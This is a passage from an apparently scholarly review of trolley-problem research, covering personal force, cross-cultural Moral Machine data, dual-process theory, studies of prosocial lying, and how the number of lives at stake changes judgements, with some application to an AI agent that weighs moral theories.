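Greene calls the combination of force and intention an approximate explanation and points to results it doesn't account for. The trapdoor and loop cases both use the victim as a means without personal force, so they should get similar ratings, but the trapdoor got about 5.1 and the loop 5.9. The push off the footbridge also scored about a point lower than the push to reach the switch. Greene and colleagues speculate that dropping a man onto a track is an extra harm in itself, and that pushing a man aside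 seems less bad than using his body to block a trolley. Both comparisons are between participants in separate experiments, so they are less reliable than the comparisons within each table.

### Whether personal force ought to matter

Greene uses these findings to argue that we should trust our objection to the push less if it depends partly on something morally irrelevant. If a friend rang from the tracks to ask what to do, he says, you would not reply that it depends on whether they would have to push the man or could use a switch. Cushman and Greene (2011) likewise observe that physical force affects people's moral intuitions, although people tend to regard it as morally irrelevant. Greene thinks the distinction between means and side effects may also reflect the limits of our minds rather than a moral truth, and that understanding such influences favours consequentialism.

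The argument gives us a reason to treat the push and the trapdoor alike, but no reason to change one judgement rather than the other. Someone could become more willing to push, or could decide they had been too lenient about the trapdoor because using a switch feels less like killing. The average rating for the trapdoor was only about the middle of the scale, so many participants were uneasy about it too.

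A deontologist can also accept that personal force is irrelevant and still object to using the man as a means. If people rejected the push only because of personal force, the surveys would give no support to the doctrine of double effect, but intention seems to have some effect of its own in the earlier dilemmas.

Judgements can also shift when people see two dilemmas together. Barak Corren et al. (2016) used the push dilemma and a version in which a switch drops the man onto the track. When people had to choose between two harmful acts, they preferred the one that would save more lives. This suggests that the method matters less when both options involve killing somebody than when people judge one act by itself.

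### The same dilemmas around the world

Most of the early participants were Americans. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) used a far bigger sample, drawn from visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. The site also had a "Classic" mode with the switch, loop and footbridge cases. Over 20 months, about 70,000 people answered all three in ten languages, including at least 200 people from each country in the study.

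Visitors saw two pictures side by side, one for each possible decision, under the question "What should the man in blue do?" Averaged across countries, these percentages chose to sacrifice the one person:

| Case | Victim used as a means | Personal force | Chose to sacrifice one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | 81% |
| Loop | Yes, though some dispute this | No | 72% |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 51% |

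In all 42 countries, support was highest for the switch, lower for the loop, and lowest for the footbridge. Support fell by 9 percentage points from the switch to the loop, and by another 21 from the loop to the footbridge. The first drop was similar in the countries with large samples, while the second varied a good deal, so cultures seem to differ more over the push than over the loop.

The first drop, from the switch case to the loop case, is some evidence that using the victim as a means matters even without personal force, contrary to the results for the new stories in Greene and colleagues' experiment. But the two cases also have different track layouts, and each visitor saw all three cases, which may have made them notice differences they would have ignored in a single story.

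The 51% for the footbridge case is surprisingly high, since psychologists usually report that most people reject the push. The sample may partly explain this. Of the roughly 20,000 visitors who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, about three quarters were men, three quarters were under 32 and three quarters had a college education. They were also more left-wing and less religious than average. Awad and colleagues cite other research in which approval of such sacrifices rose over recent decades, to between about 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. The percentages therefore describe the website's visitors better than the populations of the 42 countries. The order of the three cases is less likely to be a result of who was sampled, because it was the same in every country.

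Philosophers are much less willing to push. A 2020 survey published on PhilPeople, a website for philosophers, asked what one ought to do in the footbridge case. Of the 1,740 philosophers who answered, about 56% accepted or leaned towards not pushing and 22% towards pushing. Most of the rest were undecided, found the question unclear or thought it had no true answer. The Moral Machine offered only two answers, and among the philosophers who took one of those two sides, 28% favoured pushing (author's arithmetic).

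These results make it hard for a designer to get credences from a survey. If the designer set an agent's credence in utilitarianism to the share of people who sacrifice one person, the result for the same visitors would be 0.81, 0.72 or 0.51, depending on which dilemma they saw. Confidence in a theory should not change with the method of killing. The answers are more useful for working out how bad people think a push is compared with a switch.

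The second large study, by Bago and colleagues (2022), tested personal force and intention more directly by repeating Greene and colleagues' experiments with more than 27,000 people in 45 countries. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that people in all 45 gave the utilitarian answer more readily in the switch case than in the footbridge case. Bago and colleagues grouped the countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters and found that personal force made a sacrifice less acceptable in each. The evidence that force matters only when the harm is intended was clear in the Western cluster but inconclusive in the other two, where the result depended on which participants the researchers excluded. A general human dislike of personal force therefore has better support than a general rule linking force to intention.

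People who answer online surveys may resemble one another wherever they live. *Beyond Trolleyology* also describes a study of indigenous people in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, who preferred the utilitarian answer less strongly than Canadians did.

Awad and colleagues think that a pattern found in every country probably comes from basic processes in human thinking and not from cultural norms. *Beyond Trolleyology* doesn't settle the matter, and *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that Awad and colleagues give no evidence for this inference. The objection is fair, since different cultures can teach the same norm. For example, parents everywhere tell children not to shove other people, but hardly any teach them a rule about railway switches.

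Countries differed much more in how willing people were to sacrifice someone than in how they ranked the cases. Americans were much more willing than people in China or Japan, but Awad and colleagues warn against treating this as the difference between West and East. The United States was among the most willing Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least willing Eastern ones, so comparing them exaggerates the gap.

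The researchers' own explanation is relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Other experiments have found that people place less trust in someone who approves of sacrificing one person to save several. That opinion is therefore risky to hold where friends are hard to replace. Across the 23 countries with data, willingness to sacrifice rose with relational mobility (correlations of 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge). The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for national income, religiosity and individualism.

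Asian countries mostly drove this result, and the published statistics imply that there were only about six (author's arithmetic). The experiments on trust were also done in Western societies, where relational mobility is high. Awad and colleagues note that one could equally have predicted the opposite, because people who can easily change friends have to compete harder to seem trustworthy. The correlation suggests that fear of losing friends affects people's answers, but it can't prove this.

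### Emotion, reasoning and missing information

The best-known explanation of these judgements is the dual-process theory. Greene (2009) argues in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction* that automatic emotional responses drive typically deontological judgements, such as refusing to push, while slower, more deliberate reasoning drives typically utilitarian ones. On this theory, the thought of pushing a man provokes an emotional response strong enough to override the calculation that five lives are more than one. The thought of diverting a trolley provokes a weaker response, so people usually follow the calculation.

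Greene and colleagues cite evidence from brain scans, patients with brain damage and behavioural experiments. Patients with damage to a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in emotion approve of harmful sacrifices more often than other people do. In one experiment, a distracting mental task slowed people's utilitarian answers but not their deontological ones. Both findings fit the theory, since the damage should weaken the emotional response and the distraction should hinder reasoning.

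Greene insists that the dual-process theory is independent of the findings about personal force, in a reply to critics who he says had confused the two. The theory describes how people reach a judgement, while personal force is a feature of the act they are judging. Psychologists could discover that some other feature triggers the emotional response without having to give up the two processes. The ratings for the pole and the trapdoor also do not by themselves show that emotion produced them, because the participants only read a story and circled a number.

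Greene and colleagues suggest a possible reason why force and intention matter most in combination, which they offer as an idea for further research. People plan movements by imagining a goal and the muscle force that will achieve it. A part of the mind that monitors these plans might reject any plan whose goal is to harm someone by direct force. It would miss harm done through a switch, because the plan for the movement ends at the switch, and harm that is a side effect, because that isn't part of the goal.

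Another proposal, which Greene calls the most promising, is that people learn to dislike kinds of action that have led to bad results before. Pushing people has usually hurt them, so pushing feels wrong even when we know it would save lives. The theory also explains why people feel uncomfortable firing a fake gun at someone, even though this involves no personal force and does no damage. Such feelings would usually be sensible guides but would mislead people in unusual cases.

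Kusev and colleagues (2016), in *Judging the Morality of Utilitarian Actions*, argue that many dilemmas describe the available actions and their consequences incompletely, so people have to fill in the gaps. When they described both fully, participants chose the utilitarian answer more often. Some people may therefore refuse to push because they doubt the plan, not because of an emotional reaction or a moral rule.

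Greene and colleagues had seen signs of this too. They told participants to suspend disbelief and excluded 31 who said they couldn't or wouldn't. Afterwards they asked the others how likely the plan was to work as described, turn out worse or turn out better in real life. People who expected it to turn out worse gave lower ratings. Personal force still made a difference after the researchers adjusted for these expectations. But they couldn't tell whether doubts about the plan had lowered the ratings, because some people may have disliked the act first and then decided that the plan wouldn't work.

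Emotion and missing information can both affect people's judgments. A fuller description could raise approval of the push and the trapdoor equally, leaving a gap that the dual-process theory could still explain. Full information counts against the theory only where it closes that gap.

### Judging an AI agent that pushes

*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments, with 626 participants, on whether people hold AI agents to a different standard from humans. In the second, participants read about a human or an AI agent in the footbridge case who either pushed the man or did nothing. They rated pushing as less moral, less permissible and more blameworthy than doing nothing. Whether the agent was a human or an AI made no clear difference.

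The first experiment found the opposite pattern in the switch case. Participants judged the AI more harshly than the human, and whether the agent had acted made little difference. Zhang and colleagues explain this with dual-process theory. They argue that the push provokes such a strong reaction that people hardly consider who did it, while the switch leaves them calm enough to think about the agent. That is plausible, but the study may also have been too small to detect a modest difference between humans and AI in the footbridge case.

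The results imply that people would blame Ecoffet and Lehman's agent for pushing someone even if that saved more lives. They don't show how people would judge the lie in the guard case.

### What the answers can show

In all the big surveys, people judged whether pushing was right rather than saying whether they would do it. Greene and colleagues asked if it was acceptable for Joe to push, Moral Machine respondents said what the man in blue should do, and philosophers said what one ought to do. These judgements predict behaviour poorly, and researchers have studied behaviour itself with virtual reality and with real stakes.

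Short written stories are good for isolating what affects people's judgements. When researchers randomly assign people to versions that differ in one detail, a reliable difference in the ratings must come from that detail or from something it brings to mind. Such comparisons show that personal force affects judgement, even though few people would name it as a reason. The stories are much worse for measuring how many people approve of pushing, because the figure depends on the wording, the answer choices and who takes part.

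Another objection is that "utilitarian" answers to these dilemmas do not reflect an impartial concern for the greater good, as Kahane and four colleagues argued in 2015. A person who pushes might mind less about hurting people. He might also ignore strangers in need, whom a utilitarian would try to help at his own expense. In that case, it would be wrong to count him as a utilitarian in a survey.

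Conway, Greene and two other researchers replied in 2018 that the answers do reflect concern for the greater good, once the analysis separates it from indifference to harm. They used a method called process dissociation, which compares two kinds of dilemma. In one kind, harming someone brings about a better result. In the other, the harm achieves too little to justify it, so both a utilitarian and a deontologist should refuse. The method then calculates two scores:

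$$U = r_2 - r_1, \qquad D = \frac{r_1}{1-U}$$

Here $r_1$ is the share of dilemmas in which a person rejects harm that would lead to a better result, and $r_2$ is the share in which they reject harm that isn't worth it. $U$ measures how much results guide their answers, and $D$ measures how strongly they reject harm when results don't decide their answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna and Ben both reject 40% of the useful harms. They would look equally utilitarian on a normal survey. Anna rejects 90% of the useless harms, so her $U$ is 0.5 and her $D$ is 0.8. Ben rejects only 50% of them, so his scores are 0.1 and 0.44. Anna dislikes harming people but still cares how many lives are at stake. Ben often approves of harm whether or not it helps anyone, and Kahane and his colleagues were worried about people like him.

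The reply works for studies that include both kinds of dilemma. It doesn't justify the label in a survey like the Moral Machine's, where every sacrifice saved five people and researchers could not tell Anna from Ben. In the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Conway and Kahane are closer than their papers suggest. Conway agrees that dilemmas don't show whether ordinary people are utilitarians or deontologists, but thinks they can reveal the psychological processes behind moral judgement. Kahane comments that the moral dilemmas we care about go far beyond trolley cases.

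The word "deontological" has a similar problem. In the footbridge case, refusing to push means doing nothing, so a refusal may come from a rule against killing or from a general reluctance to get involved. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews the CNI model, a method that separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for inaction. The method adds dilemmas in which a moral norm requires action, so people who follow norms will step in, while people who prefer to stay out of things will still do nothing.

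## Experiments on whether people will lie for a good result

The big surveys of trolley cases cover levers and pushes, so they don't show how people judge the lie in the guard case. The closest evidence comes from games played for small sums of money. Levine and Schweitzer (2014), in *Are liars ethical?*, asked people to judge a player who had lied to help somebody. Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, had people decide whether to lie, and also gave them a trolley problem in which real lives could depend on their answer.

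### Judging someone who lied to help

A prosocial lie is one that benefits someone other than the liar. Levine and Schweitzer use the term more narrowly, for lies meant to benefit the person being lied to, such as telling a host that his meatloaf was delicious. They call such a lie altruistic if it also leaves the liar worse off.

The experiments use a deception game for two players. The sender sees a number from 1 to 5, which is always 4, and tells the receiver either that number or a different one. The receiver, who knows nothing about the payoffs, then picks a number, usually the one the sender named. In the first study, a correct pick paid the sender $2 and the receiver nothing, while a wrong pick paid the sender $1.75 and the receiver $1. By lying, the sender could give up 25 cents to get the receiver a dollar.

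The participants did not play this game. Each of them learned what one sender had done and rated that sender from 1 to 7. These are the averages for the 196 people in the first study:

| Rating of the sender | Lied and gave up 25 cents | Told the truth and kept the 25 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.03 | 4.30 |
| Benevolent | 5.36 | 3.98 |
| Honest | 3.50 | 5.06 |

Participants rated the liar as less honest and yet a better person. But the honest sender in this comparison was also the greedy one, so the ratings could reflect a dislike of greed more than a view of lying.

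### Separating the lie from its intention and its outcome

Levine and Schweitzer dealt with this in their second study by changing the game in two ways. They added a second set of payoffs in which the truth gave the receiver a dollar and a lie took it away, so that some honest senders were generous and some liars were selfish. They also added a computer that sometimes delivered the opposite of the sender's message. Senders believed this would happen a quarter of the time, but the researchers made it happen half the time to keep the groups equal. A sender could now lie to give the receiver a dollar, but the computer might pass on the truth and leave the receiver with nothing.

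Each of the 211 participants read about one of the eight combinations of message, intention and outcome. Whether the receiver ended up with the dollar made no detectable difference to the ratings. The message and the intention both did:

| Moral rating | Meant to help the receiver | Meant to keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | About 5.6 | 4.31 |
| Lied | 4.80 | About 3.1 |

(The two rounded figures are the author's arithmetic from the published averages, assuming groups of equal size.)

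Overall, a selfish intention lowered the sender's rating by 1.5 points and a lie lowered it by 1.0. People therefore rated the well-meaning liar higher than the selfish truth-teller, but only by half a point (p = 0.043). They gave the highest rating to the sender who was both kind and honest.

The finding about outcomes doesn't show that people would ignore the outcome of a lie if somebody died because of it. The most a receiver could lose was a dollar, and a study of this size could miss a modest effect.

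In the third study, 269 people recruited online rated senders who faced one of four sets of payoffs. Telling the truth always left the sender with $2 and the receiver with nothing, and only the effect of lying varied.

| What a lie would do | Moral rating after the truth | Moral rating after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Change nobody's payment | 4.52 | 3.58 |
| Cost the sender 25 cents and help nobody | 4.75 | 3.68 |
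| Give the receiver $1 at no cost to the sender | 3.87 | 5.03 |
| Give the receiver $1 and cost the sender 25 cents | 3.93 | 4.75 |

The top row is the best evidence here that people dislike lying in itself, because the lie changes nothing for anyone and the sender still loses about a point. This somewhat supports Ecoffet and Lehman's decision to attach a deontological penalty to the lie itself, though it doesn't show whether a lie is an eighth as bad as a push. It also suggests that people would think badly of an agent that lied to the guard and then stood still, since that lie helps nobody either.

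Participants rated honest senders about 0.7 points lower when a lie would have helped the receiver, even though these senders had sent the same message and left everyone with the same money as the honest senders in the top two rows. Participants apparently faulted them for passing up a chance to help. Whether the lie cost the sender money made no difference.

In all three studies, ratings of the sender's morality and benevolence were closely correlated (between 0.77 and 0.89). This is a weakness because many participants who called the liar moral may have meant little more than that the liar was kind. Levine and Schweitzer conclude only that benevolence sometimes counts for more than honesty.

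They also cite a survey about lies with more at stake than a dollar, in which over 55% of doctors described a prognosis more positively than the facts warranted and over 10% lied to patients outright. But even these doctors are trying to spare distress to the patient they lie to, which is very different from lying to one person to save another's life.

### Choosing whether to lie

Bénabou and colleagues' lying game is closer to the guard case, because the lie leaves the deceived person worse off and benefits someone else. The receiver had to choose between options A and B without knowing what either did. The sender knew that A sent €15 to a charity for children with cancer and that B paid the receiver €2. The sender had to tell the receiver which option "will give you the higher personal payment", so naming A was a lie. Senders learned that over 90% of receivers follow the message, and their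 own pay was the same either way.

In this game, 61% of senders lied and 39% told the truth. All of them had already chosen the €15 charity donation over €2 for another participant when no lie was involved, because the researchers excluded the few people who had not. So unless they misunderstood the game, the senders who told the truth gave up a result they wanted because getting it required a lie.

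To check for misunderstanding, Bénabou and colleagues had 122 other people play a version in which the truthful message led to the donation, and 88% told the truth. If the other 12% all lied by mistake, and people made mistakes at the same rate in the original game, then about 36% of the original senders meant to tell the truth (author's arithmetic). Confusion can therefore explain only a little of the refusal to lie.

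### A trolley problem with real patients

The same 548 people, most of them students, also faced a trolley problem about Operation ASHA, a charity that treats tuberculosis in India. With €380 the charity can treat five patients, which saves one life on average. The money was set to go to one Indian state. If the participant redirected it to another state, the researchers would triple it, which would pay for fifteen patients and save three lives on average. On the screen, a skull moved along a track towards three figures, and the participant could pull a slider to send it towards a single figure.

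Some participants made a hypothetical choice, while the others knew there was a 10% chance that the researchers would carry theirs out. Of those making a real choice, 24% left the money where it was, compared with 21% of those making a hypothetical one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). The study could detect a difference of about ten percentage points but might have missed a smaller one. Roughly a quarter of the participants also refused to divert the trolley in the ordinary switch case, which they answered a week before or after. The researchers carried out 23 of the real choices, paying for the treatment of 265 patients and saving an expected 53 lives.

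This experiment is impressive for its real stakes, but it isn't a footbridge case. Nobody pushes anyone, and a participant who moves the money arguably kills nobody, since taking a donation away from a patient looks more like withholding help. Bénabou and colleagues say that redirecting the money arguably uses the one person as a means. Thomson's test suggests otherwise, because the money would still have saved three people in the second state if all the patients in the first had recovered the day before. Capraro (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Ends versus Means"*, also warns that the dilemma may misrepresent Kant's categorical imperative. Plenty of deontologists could redirect the money with a clear conscience, so the share of participants who did so is weak evidence of how many would push someone.

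### Bribes, slogans and red lights

The participants faced four more choices between a good result and a rule. In the bribe game, a participant could donate €15 directly or pay another player €2, knowing that this player would then donate €20. In the statement game, €15 went to the charity only if the participant submitted the sentence "I support the destruction of the environment". The statement was anonymous, and the researchers promised not to use it for anything.

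In the group game, other players had already cancelled a donation. The participant could either choose the option that stood for donating, which no longer had any effect, or give €2 to a stranger. Finally, participants walked a stick figure past a row of red lights. They were told the rule was to wait at each one, but nobody enforced it, and waiting cost them about €2.

| Choice | What the better result required | Share who kept to the rule |
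|---|---|---|
| Bribe game | Paying off another player | 20% |
| Trolley problem with patients | Taking a donation away from the one | 22% |
| Group game | Abandoning a gesture that achieved nothing | 32% |
| Red lights | Breaking a pointless rule | 37% |
| Lying game | Lying to another player, who loses €2 | 39% |
| Statement game | Endorsing something repugnant | 44% |

(The trolley figure combines the real and hypothetical choices.)

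Nearly twice as many people refused to lie as refused to redirect the donation, but the two choices had different benefits. The lie earned a charity €15, while redirecting the donation saved two extra lives. Someone who won't lie for €15 might lie to save two lives, so the result doesn't show that people thought lying was worse than letting a patient die. To compare the two acts, an experimenter would have to hold the benefit constant.

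### Whether the same people refuse both

In *Ends versus Means*, people's choices in the trolley problem were weakly correlated with their choices about lying, with a correlation of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). If some people are deontologists by temperament, those who leave the trolley alone should also be the ones who won't lie. The paper's abstract, however, states that trolley choices predict none of the other choices between ends and means.

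In percentages, this small correlation means that about 54% of the people who refused to redirect the donation also refused to lie, compared with about 35% of those who redirected it (author's arithmetic from the published shares and correlation). A link of this size would remain statistically significant after a correction for the eleven games that the researchers compared with the trolley. The ordinary switch case had almost the same correlation with lying, 0.14. The two refusals do seem to be connected, but much too weakly to predict what any particular person will do.

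The trolley choice had no clear relationship with any of the other games, and people who kept to one rule did not generally keep to the rest. Just over 10% of participants chose the better result all six times. If the six choices had been unrelated, we would expect about 9% to do so (author's arithmetic). Almost nobody kept to the rule five or six times.

Almost all the participants cared about the environment, so the repugnant statement was false for nearly everyone who made it. Yet people who refused to lie to the receiver were no more likely than others to refuse to make the statement (correlation -0.06). Perhaps in the lying game they objected to deceiving someone, or to costing him €2, rather than just to saying something untrue.

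Careless answers can't fully explain these weak links. Participants answered the two versions of the trolley problem a week apart, and their answers still had a correlation of 0.50. Their choices about sharing money were also fairly consistent, and those who gave more to charity in one game tended to be more generous in all the others. But generosity hardly predicted who would keep to a rule.

Critics have doubted whether the games test people's real moral rules. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had two economists evaluate the paper. In The Unjournal's summary, *Are moral preferences stable?*, its manager David Reinstein compares the lie to bluffing in poker, and doubts that giving a player two euros has much to do with bribing an official. He seems right about the bribe, but the poker comparison is less convincing because poker players have agreed to a game in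 which everyone bluffs, and the receivers had not. But if many senders did see the lie as a bluff, the share who lied, 61%, would be higher than the share who would tell a serious lie.

Capraro raises the more basic problem that there are many deontological rules. Someone may have a firm rule against lying but none about donations or red lights. That person would look inconsistent across the six games even if they were consistent about lying. To test whether people are consistent about lying, the researchers would need several different lying games, and they used only one.

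Another possibility is that people find these choices hard and settle them almost at random. In November 2024, Bénabou and colleagues registered a plan to test this with 480 people, who can set the odds of each option in steps of 10% instead of picking one outright. If people leave the decision to chance more often when a good result requires a lie than when it requires the truth, that would suggest they are torn. The Unjournal also quotes Henkel saying that a new version of the paper is on the way.

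These results suggest that people's objections to lying and to sacrificing someone are mostly separate. If they are, the single credence in deontology that Ecoffet and Lehman's agent uses will misrepresent many people. An agent whose credences are meant to reflect what people do would represent them better if it split that credence between a ban on lying and a ban on killing.

### From a kind lie to a lie that helps to kill

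Most people in these experiments either approved of a helpful liar or lied for charity themselves. It would be a mistake to infer that they would accept the lie to the guard. The lies have very different effects, as this comparison with Kant's murderer at the door shows:

| Lie | Person deceived | Effect on that person | Who benefits | Who else is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Schweitzer's helpful lie | The receiver | Gains $1 | The receiver | Nobody, or the liar by 25 cents |
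| Bénabou and colleagues' lie | The receiver | Loses €2 | Children with cancer | Nobody |
| Lie to the murderer | The murderer | Fails to find his victim | The friend | Nobody |
| Lie to the guard | The guard | Fails to protect the man | The people on the track | The large man, who dies |

The receiver who gains a dollar would probably thank the liar, but the guard would be horrified, because the lie leads him to unwittingly help cause the death of the man he was supposed to protect. Approval of a helpful lie may depend on whether it benefits the person deceived. When Levine and Schweitzer removed that benefit, the liar went from being rated above the truth-teller to being rated about a point below.

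Bénabou and colleagues' game shows that many people will also lie when the deceived person loses by it, but he loses only €2 and nobody else loses anything. A person can reasonably think that a good cause justifies making a stranger lose €2 but not making another stranger lose his life. She can draw that line by looking at what the lie is for, without a special theory of lying.

Levine and Schweitzer's result about intention supports the same conclusion, though not very clearly. Their participants judged liars largely by their intentions. In the number game, a sender was trying either to help or to keep the money, but the rescuer who lies to the guard is trying both to save five people and to get close enough to a man to push him. Participants might excuse the lie because of the rescue, or they might see it as the first step of a killing, and the number game doesn't show which they would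 do.

Neither team combined the lie and the trolley in one dilemma. A survey could do so by adapting the method Greene and colleagues used to separate touch from force, with each participant judging one version of the story. In one version, the guard has dozed off, and the rescuer walks past him and pushes the man. In another, the guard is awake, and the rescuer has to lie to him to get past. The push and the number of lives are the same, so any difference in the ratings would be due to the lie or to something it brings to mind. In a third version, the rescuer lies to persuade a railway worker to cut the power, which stops the trolley and harms nobody.

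People who reason consistently should accept lying and pushing no more often than they accept the push past the sleeping guard, since the lie has no use without the push. In the games, most people would lie for a cause they thought was good enough, which is some reason to expect only a small gap between the two versions. But the gap may be larger, because four in ten people would not tell a fairly harmless lie for a children's charity.

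## How more lives at stake change people's answers

In Greene and colleagues' footbridge stories and the Moral Machine's trolley cases, the choice is always between one death and five. Someone who would push to save ten people but not five gives the same answer in those surveys as someone who would never push. Researchers can tell these two people apart only by varying the number saved while keeping the act the same.

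### One life against hundreds

Dual-process theory holds that people need deliberate reasoning to accept killing someone to save more lives, so distracting or hurrying them should make them accept it less often. Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), in *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, examined whether this still holds when the killing saves far more than five people. In one experiment, participants answered dilemmas with different kill-save ratios (the number killed compared with the number saved) under high or low mental load. In two others, participants answered under time pressure or at their own pace. They concluded that accepting the killing can become effortless if it saves enough people for each one killed, for example when one person dies to save 500.

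There are two reasons for caution. First, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond killing one to save five* that in some of the scenarios, everyone, including the victim, would have died if nobody had acted. Killing a man who is about to die anyway is easier to accept than killing one who is safe on a bridge. Second, in the symposium by Conway and Kahane, Conway says that the effects of mental load replicate less robustly than differences between individuals do.

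Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, were among the first to ask people about killing someone to avert a catastrophe. They found that people distinguish between whether an act breaks a moral rule and whether it is wrong, all things considered. Someone can therefore think, like Johnson's threshold deontologist, that a killing breaks a rule but is still the right thing to do. Researchers who ask only whether the killing is wrong might count such a person as having no objection to it.

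### Five or fifteen, lever or push

In *Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma*, Cao and colleagues (2017) compared how the number of lives at stake affects people's answers in the switch and footbridge cases. They randomly divided 591 undergraduates into 12 groups of about 49. Each group read one of the two cases, with either 5 or 15 workers to save and with positive, neutral or negative wording. The number of workers affected the students' answers, and the effect differed between the two cases. Students were less inclined to give the utilitarian answer when the wording was negative, and the size of this effect depended on the case and the number of workers.

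Approval of the switch has less room to rise, so a difference of this kind doesn't establish that people care less about numbers when they have to push. In the Moral Machine, 81% of visitors accepted the switch and 51% the push when five lives were at stake. Suppose that tripling the number saved doubled the odds of acceptance in both cases. Acceptance would rise by 9 percentage points for the switch, to 90%, and by 17 points for the push, to 68% (author's arithmetic). Numbers would seem to matter more for the push even though they had the same effect on the odds. To show that having to push makes people less responsive to numbers, a study would have to find a difference that doesn't depend on the starting level.

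### Whether people count the ratio or the difference

Ryazanov and colleagues' experiments give the clearest figures, although they don't involve pushing anyone. In the first, 110 people recruited online read about Harry, who can save a group from a terrorist attack with a plan that requires a bystander's death. Each participant read one version of the story and rated how confident they were that Harry should carry out the plan, from -5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should). In the last column, every rating above 0 counts as a vote for the plan.

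| Harry's plan | Expected lives saved per life lost | Average rating | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 to save 100 | 1.01 | -2.23 | 26.9% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 2 | 0.11 | 48.1% |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | 100 | 2.20 | 80.0% |
| Take a 2% chance of killing 1 to save 2 | 100 | 2.04 | 81.5% |

The first two plans both save a net one life, but people rated the first much lower. They seem to have responded to the ratio of lives saved to lives lost rather than to the net number saved. A second experiment with 135 people supports this. It kept the ratio at two by comparing killing 1 to save 2, killing 10 to save 20 and killing 100 to save 200. Between 48% and 59% favoured each plan, with no reliable difference between them, though with only about 45 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

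In the guard case only one man dies, so the ratio is X and the difference is X - 1, and either would produce the same pattern. The distinction matters for agents that may have to harm several people. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the switch a deontological score of -1 whether it hit one person or two. If the penalty were instead $w$ for each person killed, an agent that adds up its scores weighted by credence would kill $K$ people to save $N$ when

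$$\frac{N}{K} > 1 + w\,\frac{C_D}{C_U}$$

where $C_D$ and $C_U$ are its credences in deontology and utilitarianism (author's derivation). This agent would respond to the ratio, as Ryazanov and colleagues' participants did.

The later experiments used a more detailed story. A missile is heading for a house, and Bob can destroy it with a rocket, but the explosion will kill people standing in a field. Two samples, of 616 and 603 people, included groups who judged the same three choices with every outcome certain:

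| Bob's choice | In favour, first sample | In favour, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 4 to save 5 | 64% | 72% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 80% | 87% |
| Kill 1 to save 5 | 86% | 93% |

About half the participants would let Harry kill one person to save two, but at least 80% would let Bob do so. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that the added detail made people more confident. The doctrine of double effect could also explain the difference. Harry's plan requires the bystander's death, whereas the deaths in the field are a side effect of stopping the missile.

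The other groups in these samples judged uncertain outcomes. A 1% chance of killing 100 people to save five was about as acceptable as killing one person for certain. People were much less accepting when the benefit was uncertain. While 93% would kill one person to save five from certain death, only 44% would do so to protect 500 people who each had a 1% chance of being hit, though the expected number saved was five in both cases.

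The effect of uncertainty in the guard case also depends on its source. If the guard doesn't believe the lie, the rescuer never reaches the large man to push him. Doubt about the lie therefore lowers the expected deaths from the push and the expected number saved in the same proportion, so their ratio doesn't change. Doubt about whether a man's body can stop a trolley lowers only the expected number saved.

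### Thresholds and doubts that look like them

Ryazanov and colleagues argue that threshold deontology is the only theory that fits all the answers. A strict consequentialist would approve all of Harry's plans, including the one that kills 99 people to save 100, and an absolutist would reject any plan that certainly kills someone. If the groups were alike and people answered consistently, at most about 27% of people were strict consequentialists and at most 20% were absolutists, so the answers of at least half depended on the ratio (author's arithmetic).

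These figures are rough. Each participant judged only one plan, so nobody was observed changing their answer as the number of lives at stake rose. Only about 30 participants judged the plan that would save 100 people by killing one, so the share who would refuse could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 38%. We also can't tell what share of people would never push, because Harry's plan doesn't say how the bystander dies. With Bob's rocket, as few as 7% refused to kill one person to save five.

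There is also a rival explanation. Suppose a participant is a strict consequentialist but thinks the plan has only a probability $p$ of working, while its victims will certainly die. She expects it to save $pN$ people and kill $K$, so she approves it when

$$pN > K, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{N}{K} > \frac{1}{p}$$

A person who accepts no constraint against killing will approve killing 99 people to save 100 only if she is more than 99% sure the plan will work. To approve killing one to save two, she must be more than 50% sure, and to approve killing one to save 100, more than 1%. Her doubts alone therefore set a minimum ratio of people saved to people killed. If participants doubted the plan to different degrees, the share in favour would rise with the ratio, as it did in the experiments.

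Telling people that a plan will certainly work doesn't solve this problem, because they often substitute their own estimates. In two experiments, *Decisions in moral dilemmas* (Shou and Song, 2017) found that participants estimated the outcomes differently in cases like the switch and the footbridge, and that these estimates were associated with their choices. Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge that people make such substitutions, and that their data don't prove that threshold deontology causes people's judgements.

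Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, propose that the mind has a system for balancing conflicting moral values, which often leads to a compromise. The footbridge dilemma allows no compromise because the only options are to push the man or not. A person who is balancing two values may therefore seem to be following a fixed rule until the researcher changes the number of lives at stake.

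### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CNI model to distinguish following a rule from a general reluctance to act. Its three parameters, each between 0 and 1, are sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and preference for inaction (I).

Participants answer four versions of each dilemma. A moral norm either forbids the act or requires it, and the act does either more good than harm or the reverse. In one dilemma, the norm forbids a surgeon from killing a patient to give his organs to others. In the versions where the norm requires action, the surgeon could stop a colleague from doing this.

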